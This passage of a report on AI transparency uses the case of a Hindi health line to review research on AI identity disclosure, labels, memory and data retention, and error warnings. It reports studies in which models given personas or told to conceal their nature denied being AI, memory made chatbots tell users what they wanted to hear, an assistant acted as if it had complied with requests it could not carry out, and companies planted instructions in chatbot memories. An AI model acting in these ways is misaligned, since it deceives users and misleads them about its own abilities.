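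Provenance tools give the mother little help. She would have to know that such a tool exists, get it and interpret the result. Detecting synthetic speech during a live call is also still an unsolved problem. These tools are better suited to platforms that screen content for their users.

Having the model disclose that it is an AI when asked works in the middle of a call and requires no screen or reading. If the developer has trained this behavior into the model, a deployer can't remove it as easily as a label. But users must first suspect that they are talking to an AI, so a mother who is sure she has reached a nurse will not ask.

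Gausen and colleagues tested whether current models tell users that they are AI. They put 20 questions about identity to six text models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's V3. They combined each question with 35 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 cases per model. For the two systems that also handle speech, GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, they also had six synthetic voices ask the questions, which added 42,000 cases for each system. Another program graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 198 of 200 sampled answers.

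When the instructions merely described a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, though Hume's disclosed this much less often. Giving the model a character with a name, age and sex, without telling it to hide anything, cut the rate to under 50% in most of the text models. Telling it to stay in character lowered the rate further, and a longer character description generally did too. When the operator told text models to conceal that they were AI, they almost never disclosed it, and adding an instruction to be honest about it when asked did not reliably restore disclosure.

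GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in voice than in text, while Hume's model did so more often in voice in some comparisons and in text in others. Deployers therefore can't assume that a line tested in text will work the same way in speech.

The role-play result is the most worrying for a health line, because well-meaning deployers often give their chatbots a character. One of the test characters was Priya, a 19-year-old female assistant, and many service chatbots have a similar persona. The tested models are old, and newer ones may do better. The tests were in English and each asked only one question, so they give no direct evidence about a Hindi voice line.

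The wording of the questions is a further limitation. All of the 20 except "Are you a human?" name some kind of machine or software, such as an AI model, a chatbot or a digital assistant. The health workers in Uttar Pradesh said they knew nothing about artificial intelligence, so a mother would be more likely to ask "Are you the nurse?" or "Sister, do you have children?"

The rules that Gausen and colleagues propose would not require disclosure in response to either question, because they treat a question about a role as compatible with being an AI, and a question about the system's life, such as how many cats it has, as too indirect. Those rules suit someone who has chosen to play a game with a fictional character, but not a first-time user, who shows her confusion through such questions. The Commission's standard protects her better because it covers users who seem confused as well as those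 who ask outright.

### What identity and intent labels do to persuasion

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what happens once a user has seen the label and taken it in. In the last week of July 2026, they recruited 1,500 British adults through Prolific, an online panel. Each participant rated one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated the policy again. Everyone used the same chatbot, which was instructed to persuade with facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

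The groups differed only in the disclosure they saw. One group saw none. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and an explanation that their conversation partner was a chatbot and not a person. The card stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, followed by a banner throughout the chat. The last group saw the same badge and explanation, plus an intent disclosure, which is a statement of what the system had been set up to achieve. Their card included the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position the chatbot would argue for, the fact that it would not admit to persuading, and a copy of its instructions.

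| Disclosure | Participants | Average shift towards the policy (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label and intent | 497 | 6.3 |

The AI label had no measurable effect on persuasion, and the analysis was precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also did not make people feel colder towards the chatbot or more manipulated by it, although 97.8% recalled it afterwards. Disclosing the intent to persuade halved the persuasive effect, with an estimated reduction for all 60 policies. It also made participants rate the conversation as more manipulative and support stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

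The label most likely failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one with no label, 98 to 99% of participants said they had been talking to an AI chatbot when asked. Almost 30% of the group with no label remembered seeing one.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr relate their result to two earlier studies. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written persuasive messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people took the model for a human. Boissin's result suggests that when people are persuaded by arguments, the source may matter little, even if they are mistaken about it.

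Disclosing intent therefore has the stronger effect, but a health line may not want that effect. Suppose a health department sets up the mother's line partly to raise vaccination rates. Telling her so respects her, but the British evidence suggests it would also make the line less persuasive on a matter where it is right. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not measure whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones, so the halved persuasion is not evidence of more appropriate reliance. The case for disclosing the aim rests on the test of material information. If the line's sponsor sells cough syrup, a mother who knew that might decide not to buy any, so the line should tell her. If the line has no aim beyond answering her, it has nothing more to disclose.

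The card in the trial was also long, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of it worked. A mother listening to a voice message would hear one sentence at most, and the experiment did not test the intent disclosure in that form. The effect might wear off with repetition. Because a dishonest deployer can misstate its aim, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

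### Whether a first-time caller would know

The 98% figure comes from people who were typing into a chat window inside an online survey. To get that far, they had to write a few coherent sentences about changing the world and pass at least one of two attention checks. They belonged to a panel whose members regularly take part in research, and they received polished paragraphs full of evidence within seconds, so they were very likely to guess that they were talking to an AI.

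Most of those clues are missing on a phone call. A caller sees no chat window, and Gausen and colleagues note that listeners can no longer rely on a robotic tone to recognize a machine. They add that people treat a synthetic voice more like a person than they treat text, even when they know it is a machine. The mother may also have called helplines staffed by people before, so a fluent reply in Hindi will fit what she expects of a nurse.

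The best evidence on calls comes from an experiment with 11,000 Chinese truck drivers. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan worked with a freight platform whose voice chatbot calls drivers to offer them loads. They randomly assigned the drivers to different versions of the call. In the ordinary version, the chatbot introduced itself as the platform's dispatcher. In another, it first called itself the platform's "AI customer service" (literally "intelligent customer service" in Chinese), then continued with the ordinary script, in which it still called itself the dispatcher.

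That one sentence made drivers 11.1 percentage points less likely to respond. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* reports that drivers were more likely to hang up.

This is evidence against the idea that everyone already knows. If nearly all the drivers had recognised the chatbot, telling them what it was should have changed little. Many of them probably took it for a person or had not made up their minds. Another possible explanation is that the phrase sounded like the start of a sales call, and Xu and colleagues did not ask drivers whom they thought they were talking to. The experiment also predates December 2022, and chatbot voices have improved a great deal since then, so they should be harder to recognise now.

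In their online appendix, Xu and colleagues report that disclosure did not reduce the share of drivers who showed an intention to take the load, which is not apparent from the headline figure. This may be because most of the drivers it put off would have turned the load down anyway. That is mildly reassuring for the health line, but a mother who hangs up on a computer may have no nurse to ring instead.

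Other versions of the call added hesitations such as "um" and "well". When the call included both the hesitations and the disclosure, drivers responded about as often as they did to the ordinary call, and the share intending to take the load was 15 points higher. The school's account presents this as a way for companies to be honest without losing business.

A reader might reasonably be wary of using this approach on a health line, because the opening sentence tells the mother that she isn't talking to a person, while every "um" afterwards suggests that she is. Drivers also gave more information to the human-sounding chatbot, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign of trust, but more trust is good for the mother only when the answers are reliable.

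### Labels on true and false content

An AI label might still be useful if it made people check more carefully, but Lin and Zhang (2026) found the reverse in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. In spring 2024 they showed 433 Chinese adults eight short posts about food safety and disease, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that it "was detected as being generated by AI", and participants rated its credibility from 1 to 5.

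The notice lowered the rating of accurate posts by 0.21 points and raised the rating of false ones by about 0.71. Without the notice, participants rated accurate posts roughly 0.8 points above false ones, and with it the gap disappeared. If the same happened on a health line, labelling the replies would make it harder for a mother to tell which ones were false.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the notice makes false claims seem objective, because people think of machines as unbiased, and makes accurate explanations seem cold. They arrived at this guess after seeing the results, having predicted the opposite pattern. They also acknowledge that most earlier studies of health and news found that labels lowered ratings uniformly. The study used only eight posts, and 85% of its participants held at least a bachelor's degree, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Still, it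 is some evidence against treating an identity label as a warning about errors, which is a separate message.

In *See, trust, and interact*, a small study of younger people outside the big cities, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested 60 pupils aged 15 to 18 at a county high school in Henan, an inland province of China, and analysed 54 questionnaires. All the pupils looked at chatbot comments and at news posts with AI-generated images. Some saw no labels, some saw a simple label such as "AI social bots" beside an account's name, and some could also open a line explaining that a large language model produced the replies.

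The simple label on comments made pupils trust the chatbot more and want to talk to it more. The same label on news posts lowered trust, and a longer, cautionary one made pupils less willing to share. Pupils who spent little time online gained most from the simple labels, while heavy users did better with the explanation.

The gain was in how much the pupils said they trusted AI and how they rated their own AI literacy, so it supports keeping labels short only indirectly. Chen and colleagues did not test whether anyone became better at recognising a wrong answer. A label that raises trust among the least experienced users could just as well increase over-reliance, especially if, as Tully and colleagues found, people who know less about AI are keener to use it. The groups were small, and even the light users were hardly beginners, since the pupils had been online for eight years on average.

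### The dispute over reminders

One of the Commission's reasons for reminders is the risk that users become attached to a chatbot, but reminders might hurt these users. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night usually knows that it is a program, so she learns nothing from a reminder. It does draw her attention to the absence of a person, and a timed notice may appear just after she has confided something painful. If she is lonely or in despair, the reminder could deepen her distress or stop her from confiding in the one place where she still does. Other people confide in a program because it isn't a person and won't gossip. A reminder would not weaken their attachment and might strengthen it.

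Gausen and colleagues object more mildly that regular announcements spoil role-play people have freely chosen. They would rather let users ask when they want to know. The Commission itself warns of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a message that is always there.

One reason to remind users that they are talking to an AI is that some of them won't ask. A child who picks up the shared phone halfway through a conversation has missed the opening notice. A user may also correctly answer in a survey that she is talking to an AI and still, after a month of kind replies, behave as if someone were looking after her. This isn't limited to companion apps, since the people whose ChatGPT histories Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected also confided in it increasingly.

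The trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provides little evidence for either side. Its banner, a reminder of sorts, stayed visible above and below the messages for the whole chat and had no meaningful effect on warmth or persuasion. But participants spent only a few minutes discussing public policy with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the result doesn't show how a bereaved person would react to a reminder after six months with a companion chatbot.

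For a health line, the best compromise is to remind people that they are talking to an AI when something in the conversation calls for it, rather than at fixed intervals. If the mother writes "Thank you, sister, will you ask about her tomorrow?", she expects somebody to follow up, and correcting her could matter to the child. A reply that tells her to watch for danger signs overnight also calls for a reminder.

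When a user of a companion app is distressed, what the message says is more important than how often it appears. All twelve state laws require providers to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to crisis services. Telling a distressed user how to reach a person is more useful than repeating that they are talking to an AI.

### Wording for text and for voice

The wording below is for the charity's line. No trial has tested it, and the charity would need to write it in the Hindi that mothers in the district speak rather than translate it from English.

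| Moment | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Start of every session | This is an AI, a computer program. It is not a nurse, and no person reads your messages. | A computer answers you. No nurse hears your message, and nobody will call you back. |
| She asks who is there, or talks as if to a person | No, this is not a nurse. It is a computer program. To speak to a nurse, ring this number. | No, I am not a nurse. I am a computer. To speak to a nurse, ring this number. |
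| She seems to expect a follow-up | A computer wrote this answer. Nobody will check on your child, so please watch her yourself. | A computer made this answer. Nobody will check on your child, so please watch her yourself. |
| The line has a further aim, such as vaccination | The health department runs this line to persuade parents to vaccinate their children. | The same sentence, spoken before any advice on vaccines. |

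The sentences use "computer" before "AI", or instead of it, because many of these users will not know the word "AI". A sentence that falls under EU law should include "AI" in the spoken version too, since Article 50(1) requires that people be informed that they are dealing with an AI system. The sentences are short and leave out how the program works. The Henan study weakly supports this, as participants who used the internet less responded best to the simple label.

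Saying "not a nurse" matters more than naming the technology, because the mother's child could be harmed if she wrongly believes that a nurse has taken on the case. The British participants gained nothing from a label because they already knew what they were talking to, but the mother may not. The truck drivers' reaction suggests that a spoken disclosure does inform people who had not realised. It also suggests that some will hang up, so the charity should give the nurse's number in the opening message if it has one. The voice should be clear and pleasant, without the hesitations that won the drivers back.

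The charity should not rely on the model to answer truthfully when users ask whether they are talking to a person. A simple persona lowered disclosure so much in the tests by Gausen and colleagues that the charity should either drop the persona or have a separate program recognise these questions and play a recorded answer. That program has to catch "Are you the nurse?" and "Sister, are you there?" as well as "Are you an AI?".

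The sentence about vaccination is the only one in the table with trial evidence that its kind of content changes what people accept, and using it will probably make the charity somewhat less persuasive. None of the sentences mentions accuracy. Lin and Zhang's participants became worse at separating true posts from false ones when they saw an AI notice, so the mother will need to be told separately that the AI can make mistakes.

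## Telling users what the system remembers

ChatGPT can keep a note of something a user said even after the user deletes the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT in March that she has started having contraceptive injections, then deletes the conversation because her family shares the phone. If ChatGPT saved a separate note about the injections, it could mention them when her husband opens the app in June to ask why his wife keeps getting headaches.

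The woman thought that deleting a conversation also deleted everything the system had kept from it. Anyone explaining a chatbot's memory has to distinguish five things that users tend to confuse: the current conversation, saved memory, stored chat history, the use of chats for training, and the reading of chats by company staff.

### Five things that people call memory

The current conversation is everything the user and the program have exchanged since the chat began. A language model keeps nothing between messages, so the app sends it the conversation so far with each new message from the user.

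Saved memory is information about a user that the app keeps and uses in later conversations. The app writes a short note, such as "has a daughter aged three", and later gives it to the model along with a new question. Stored chat history is the record of old conversations, which a user can scroll back through. Some apps also search this record for useful details, so a chatbot can bring up an old conversation even if the app saved no note about it.

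Training means that the developer uses chats to adjust the internal numbers of a future model. This doesn't produce a file about the user, though models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. Reading by staff, the simplest of the five, means that employees or contractors look at a conversation, perhaps to investigate abuse or grade the answers.

The rules differ between products. Those in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and, for Claude, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* The rules for Gemini, Google's chatbot, come from Google (2025) and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

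| | How long it lasts | Who can see it | What deletion does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Until the user starts a new chat | Whoever holds the phone | A new chat starts afresh but leaves the old one in the history |
| Saved memory | Until someone deletes it or the system rewrites it | Whoever can open the account | Removes the note but not the chat it came from |
| Stored chat history | Until someone deletes it (ChatGPT); 18 months by default (Gemini) | Whoever can open the account | Clears the screen at once and the company's systems within 30 days, with exceptions (ChatGPT, Claude) |
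| Use for training | Up to five years for the training copy (Claude) | Some company staff | Keeps the chat out of future training but does not change finished models (Claude) |
| Reading by staff | Up to three years for a reviewed chat (Gemini); up to two for a flagged one (Claude) | Authorised staff and contractors | Leaves reviewed copies in place (Gemini) |

### How the settings work in late 2026

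Removing one fact from ChatGPT can take several steps. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned the fact, then to look for it in the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Asking ChatGPT to forget a saved memory deletes it, while asking it not to mention something only changes what comes up in replies. Few people would expect "forget my injections" and "don't bring up my injections" to have different effects. *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which examined the settings of six chatbots, similarly found that controlling data in ordinary language is flexible but often ambiguous.

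ChatGPT's newer memory also changes without the user doing anything, because it replaces the fixed list of notes with a summary that the system continually updates. This builds on a background process known as "dreaming", according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The summary can omit things that ChatGPT still uses, so a woman who finds nothing there about her injections can't be sure ChatGPT has forgotten them.

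Anthropic turns on Claude's memory by default in personal accounts. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns on a setting for them, and it never saves government ID numbers or immigration status. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it. Not saving health information would protect the woman with the injections, but a mother whose child is allergic to penicillin would have to mention the allergy every time.

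Gemini users can turn off the setting that keeps their activity, which also stops Google from training on their chats, but they then lose each conversation after 72 hours, as TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* points out. Google (2026) lists a separate setting for the memory summary, so a user could easily turn off one setting and believe she had turned off both. In April 2026 Google extended personalisation based on past chats to users worldwide and described memory as a feature that requires consent, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

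Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, so it is particularly relevant to people who reach AI through that app. Li and colleagues included it in their walkthrough, but they finished that in January 2025, and Meta may have changed the settings in the nearly two years since. Anyone explaining Meta AI should try each control in the current app before describing it.

Training is controlled separately from memory. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that training is on by default for personal accounts and that turning memory off does not turn it off. Voice mode has another control, which matters to people who only speak to the app. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* compares ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and concludes that all the major providers now train on consumer chats by default. This needs qualifying for Claude, because Anthropic required existing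 users to choose a setting before they could continue (Anthropic, 2025).

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Anthropic keeps conversations sent with feedback for up to five years. A new user who presses thumbs up to be polite has no reason to suspect either.

Christakis found that staff at all five companies can read users' chats in some circumstances. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to do so for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the model if the user has not opted out. Even a careful reader could get the wrong idea about Claude, because one Anthropic help page lists only two exceptions to the rule that employees cannot access chats: feedback and enforcement of its usage policy. But Anthropic's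 *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes a small number of training staff who can access the chats of users who have allowed training, with the users' identities removed.

A court order can also prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete data. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that it was preserving deleted and temporary chats because of a court order, which angered users who had believed the chats were gone.

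A deployer can't just copy these rules into its own explanation, because the rules for its service may be very different from the settings in the ChatGPT app. If a charity builds its health line on an OpenAI model, it uses a business service, and by default OpenAI does not train on content sent through that service. The charity also keeps its own copy of what mothers send. Its users need to know both the charity's rules and those of its suppliers.

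### What chatbots save, and what people believe they save

Most memories are saved without the user asking. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested copies of their data under EU law and donated them. The researchers found no request to save anything for 96% of the 2,050 memories in the files. They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests in other languages, but a larger dataset shows a similar pattern. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella found signs of a request for 0.6% of 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan.

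Dash and colleagues classed 28% of the memories as containing personal data, and 7% as containing the kinds that EU law protects most strictly, such as health data. About a third of participants had something about their health in memory, although under OpenAI's policy ChatGPT was not supposed to save such details unless asked. Psychological details, such as a fear of failure when making career decisions, appeared in 52% of memories. These percentages are approximate, because a language model classified the memories and agreed with human annotators on the personal-data categories only 74% of the time. Most of the memories were accurate, with 84% based directly on what the user had said.

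Garimella's figures are more reassuring about the typical memory. About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. But 23 were detailed medical records, some listing drugs and doses. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass, and it relied on a language model to sort the memories.

Educated users can also be confused about what AI systems remember. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, nearly all of them university-educated, and found four ways of thinking about memory. Some thought it lasted only as long as one chat. Others thought their conversations were used to train the model, and that strangers might then come across them. People with more technical knowledge tended to think the program picked out points and stored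 them separately, which is close to how saved memory works. Many didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

Someone who thinks memory ends with the chat will open a new one and wrongly assume that the program has no information about her. Someone who thinks memory and training are the same thing may turn memory off and wrongly believe that the company has stopped training on her chats.

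*AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 20 ChatGPT users interviewed were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. They also thought that its memory was accurate and detailed, and that it never forgot. In OpenAI's own tests, however, ChatGPT's factual recall was 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% the year before, according to Windows Report. The belief is risky for parents, because a mother who mentioned an allergy in spring may assume in autumn that the program is allowing for it. A health line should ask again about anything that affects a dose.

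Memory can also change the advice itself, and users are unlikely to notice. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes research with 38 people in which memory made chatbots more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. If a mother has often told a health line that the clinic is hard to reach, a saved note saying so might make the line slower to send her there. Nobody has shown this happening on a health line, but the charity could test for it by asking the same questions with and without the note.

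Voice devices also leave users unsure who is listening. Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, worked closely with five older adults who were learning to use smart speakers and had tried reporting health data through them. The participants did not know who could access their data, and struggled to tell the device's own functions from other companies' apps. Someone who can't tell them apart can't know which company holds her recording. The participants were not very worried at first, and raised more specific concerns only when the researchers showed them cards based on their own use of the device. Low worry in a survey may therefore just mean that people have not pictured what happens to their data.

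### When a relative has the phone

Privacy pages mostly describe what the company may do with a chat. But when people share a phone, the person most likely to read their chats is a husband, a mother-in-law or a child. Company rules on staff access would not have protected the health worker in Uttar Pradesh whose husband read her messages.

Saved memory makes such intrusion easier. Reading months of chats takes patience, but as Garimella observes, anyone wanting a quick picture of a person's life would choose the memory file. On a shared phone, a relative could get that picture in seconds by asking the chatbot what it remembers. The file may describe the relatives too. In Garimella's data, 205 of the 766 users had memories that identified somebody else, such as a child, a spouse or a former partner.

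A family account has the same weakness even when everyone has a separate device. Cuadra and colleagues point out that Amazon's Alexa by default saves requests to an online account, along with background noise and conversations it recorded by accident. Anyone with the password can listen to them, including the grandchild who set up the speaker. Relatives can also delete or change chats by accident. J.E., a ten-year-old who shares an account with family, complains that this sometimes happens in the OpenAI forum post *Please Add a Chat Lock to Protect Important Conversations*.

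Providers have started to offer some protection. ChatGPT now lets some accounts lock chats, which hides them from the ordinary chat list and search results. A PIN or fingerprint opens them, according to Android Authority. ChatGPT doesn't use new messages from a locked chat in ordinary chats, but locking does not remove what it has already remembered. If the woman in the opening example had locked her conversation afterwards instead of deleting it, her husband could still have received the same reply. A fingerprint lock also wouldn't keep him out if his fingerprint opens the phone.

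Users have to plan ahead to use private modes. A ChatGPT user must decide before a temporary chat begins whether it can use existing memories, and a Claude user must turn memory off before sending her first message. People often don't know at that point that the conversation will become private. A woman may start by asking about a headache and mention her injections only when the program asks what medicines she takes.

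Mixing up users' saved details can be dangerous. The charity's line identifies people by phone number, so if the mother's sister-in-law borrows the phone to ask about her own baby, the program may use the saved age of a three-year-old and suggest too large a dose. The line should say whose details it is using ("Is this about Asha, who is three?") before giving any advice that depends on age. When the subject is contraception or violence at home, however, it should never mention a saved detail unless the user brings it up first, because it can't detect who is listening.

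### Four ways to tell users

Deployers can tell users about the system's memory at sign-up, before or when it saves something, or whenever users ask. There is little evidence for any of these options, and most of it comes from interviews in which people said what they wanted.

A notice at sign-up is easy to provide and can cover everything, but users see it before the system has saved anything, so they have nothing concrete to think about. Gemini's interface has an unusually candid warning not to enter anything you would not want a reviewer to see. Christakis praises its openness but argues that warnings are not enough while the product itself encourages people to confide. On a health line the warning would be useless, because a mother can't get advice about her child without describing the illness. None of the memory studies above tested a sign-up notice, but Christakis cites a British study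 in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, so existing notices have evidently not taught most people much.

When the system tells the user that it has saved something, she hears about one specific fact and can correct it. Claude shows such a notice each time it saves something on a sensitive topic, for users who have allowed this. Old versions of the mobile app cannot show the notice, so Anthropic sensibly stops them from saving the sensitive detail at all. A voice line could follow the same rule and save only what it announces. However, the announcement comes after the detail is saved, other people may overhear it, and users will stop listening if there are too many announcements.

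Users have the most control when the system asks before saving or using a memory. The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to give explicit consent when a memory is created. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters and found a wider range of preferences. One wanted the companion to ask before each use of a memory, while others cared more about inspecting, correcting and deleting what it kept. Nobody objected to being asked, though Guo and colleagues warn that constant requests would interrupt the conversation.

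Dash and colleagues found that in conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it created one memory for roughly every 11 messages from the user. If it asked permission before saving each one, users would soon say yes automatically. A health line that saves only ages, illnesses and medicines could ask far less often, and a question like "Shall I remember for next time that she is three?" takes a few seconds to say.

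Guo and colleagues also distinguish permission to keep a fact from permission to use it and permission to mention it. They wrote instructions telling a model to check a memory before using it and sometimes to ask first, then tried them on five models in 80 invented scenarios. Two other language models judged the replies and preferred those written under the instructions, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The comparison involved no users and did not test asking first separately from the other instructions.

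A spoken command such as "What do you know about me?" suits people who cannot read a settings menu. ChatGPT and Claude both let users ask in the chat to change what the system remembers. Reading the list aloud could also reveal things the user never said. Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies trying to plant instructions in chatbots' memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons, so that the chatbots would treat the companies as trusted sources.

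The command only helps users who know it exists, and anyone else holding the phone can use it too. The model's answer may also be wrong. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, found 450 programming conversations in which users seemed to expect abilities the assistant lacked, such as web access or memory of earlier sessions. The assistant plainly refused in only a minority of them, and sometimes responded as if it had complied. Those conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable, but deployers should still avoid the risk altogether by having the line read the answer from its stored records instead of letting the model compose one.

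For the charity's line, asking before saving is the best choice, with the spoken command as a backup for people who want to check later. The sign-up notice can then be very short. Leaving memory off by default could also avoid some of these difficulties, though that would change the product rather than explain it.

### A memory policy in four spoken sentences

Suppose the charity's lawyer has written a memory policy for the line. It allows the system to "persist salient attributes of dependants" under the caller's number, which in practice means saving children's ages, illnesses and medicines. The charity keeps voice recordings for 90 days and backup copies for another 30, or longer if the law requires. Authorised staff may listen to the recordings when they investigate a complaint. Deleting the chat on a phone does not affect the charity's records, and a spoken request to forget applies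 only to the saved details about dependants.

A first attempt at putting this into plain words produced four friendly sentences, all of them wrong or misleading.

| First draft | What is wrong with it | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The line remembers your child's age. | It also saves illnesses and medicines, and uses them for anyone on that number. | This line saves your children's ages, illnesses and medicines, and uses them when anyone asks from this number. |
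| We erase your voice after three months, and nobody listens to it. | Backups last another month, the law may require longer, and staff may listen. | We usually erase voice recordings within four months, and until then our staff may listen to them. |
| If you delete this chat, it is gone. | Only the copy on the phone is gone. | Deleting this chat from your phone does not erase our copies. |
| Say "forget" and we will forget you. | The recordings remain. | Say "forget" and we will erase what we saved about your children, but not the recordings. |

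The corrected sentences total 62 words in English. The charity should play them when the line first asks to save something, well away from advice about danger signs. They don't mention training because this charity does not train on the recordings. If it did, the request for consent should include that.

Even if the sentences match the policy, the software may not do what the policy promises. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found that chatbots sometimes bring back memories a user has deleted. A staff member should therefore use a test phone to tell the line about an invented child, say "forget", and then ask a question that would bring the child up if the system still remembered. An engineer should then check the database for any record of the child and, after four months, check the backups for the recording. The companies that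 turn speech into text and supply the language model may also hold copies. If one of them keeps recordings for a year, the second sentence is misleading even though the charity has followed its own policy. The charity has to repeat these checks whenever it changes a supplier or a supplier changes its terms.

The check also finds a mistake in the line's written opening notice, which tells the mother that no person reads her messages. That is untrue if staff can read them after a complaint. "No nurse is reading this now" would be accurate and would still tell her that nobody is watching over the child.

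The fourth sentence is true but awkward, and some listeners will hear "erase" and miss the exception. The charity could gauge how many by asking a few mothers to repeat the sentence in their own words. It would be better to make the word "forget" erase the recordings too, except any the charity must keep by law, and then rewrite the sentence to match.

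## Warning users about errors before they start

Most chatbots warn users about errors with a generic disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The wording is the same whether someone has asked for a recipe or a dose of paracetamol. It leaves out which errors the system makes, on which tasks, and what to do about them. The mother with the coughing child can't tell from such a notice that she should be more suspicious of a dose than of advice about fluids. If she decides to check, she is two hours from a clinic and has to work out how to do it.

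The health workers in Uttar Pradesh heard something close to a generic disclaimer in the video, and most still said they would trust the app.

Most people in the United States already know that AI can make mistakes, which is the disclaimer's basic message. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Seventy per cent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% thought it never does. Respondents also highlighted the words they liked and disliked in sample notices. Four times as many people liked "Verify the results" as disliked it, compared with only 1.5 times as many for "AI can make mistakes". Many wanted more detail, such as how to check, how often AI is wrong and which topics are more reliable.

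But people may like a sentence without acting on it. Respondents also liked reading that AI is constantly improving, which gives them nothing to act on and might make them trust AI more. Kelley and colleagues, who work for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, recommend telling users about such improvements. They also advise against repeating vague warnings, but add that new users may need reminders more often.

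The caveats that models add to their answers are not a reliable substitute for a warning beforehand. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test of chatbots on low back pain, health disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers about images. Someone who sends a photograph because she cannot write may get fewer warnings than someone who types.

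### What trials of disclaimers have found

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard ChatGPT warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis, and could then switch. The switching rate was 15.9% with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one.

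This is weaker evidence against disclaimers than the title suggests. As Kıyak and colleagues recognise, the students followed the AI so rarely that a warning could hardly have made them more careful. People who trust AI more might react differently. The estimate is also imprecise, because the data are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a switch or more than doubling them. And since both diagnoses were plausible, the trial could not show whether students became better at rejecting bad advice.

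In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured appropriate reliance. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities in images, with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. A disclaimer that stayed on screen improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions without adding much time. But people generally gained more confidence when they had wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than when they had judged it correctly.

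*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies, including both of these. An organisation-backed adviser is a system that users reasonably assume gives information on an organisation's behalf, such as an airline's chatbot or the charity's health line. The review separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) from verification (checking it) and reliance. A mother might doubt a dose but have nobody to ask. She might ask a neighbour who is also mistaken, or learn the right dose from a health worker and still give the dose the line recommended.

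General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but Blanchard and colleagues found that they had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a message discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular AI-generated falsehoods. More specific information did better. When another team told users where an AI system tended to fail, the users caught more of its errors in three kinds of task.

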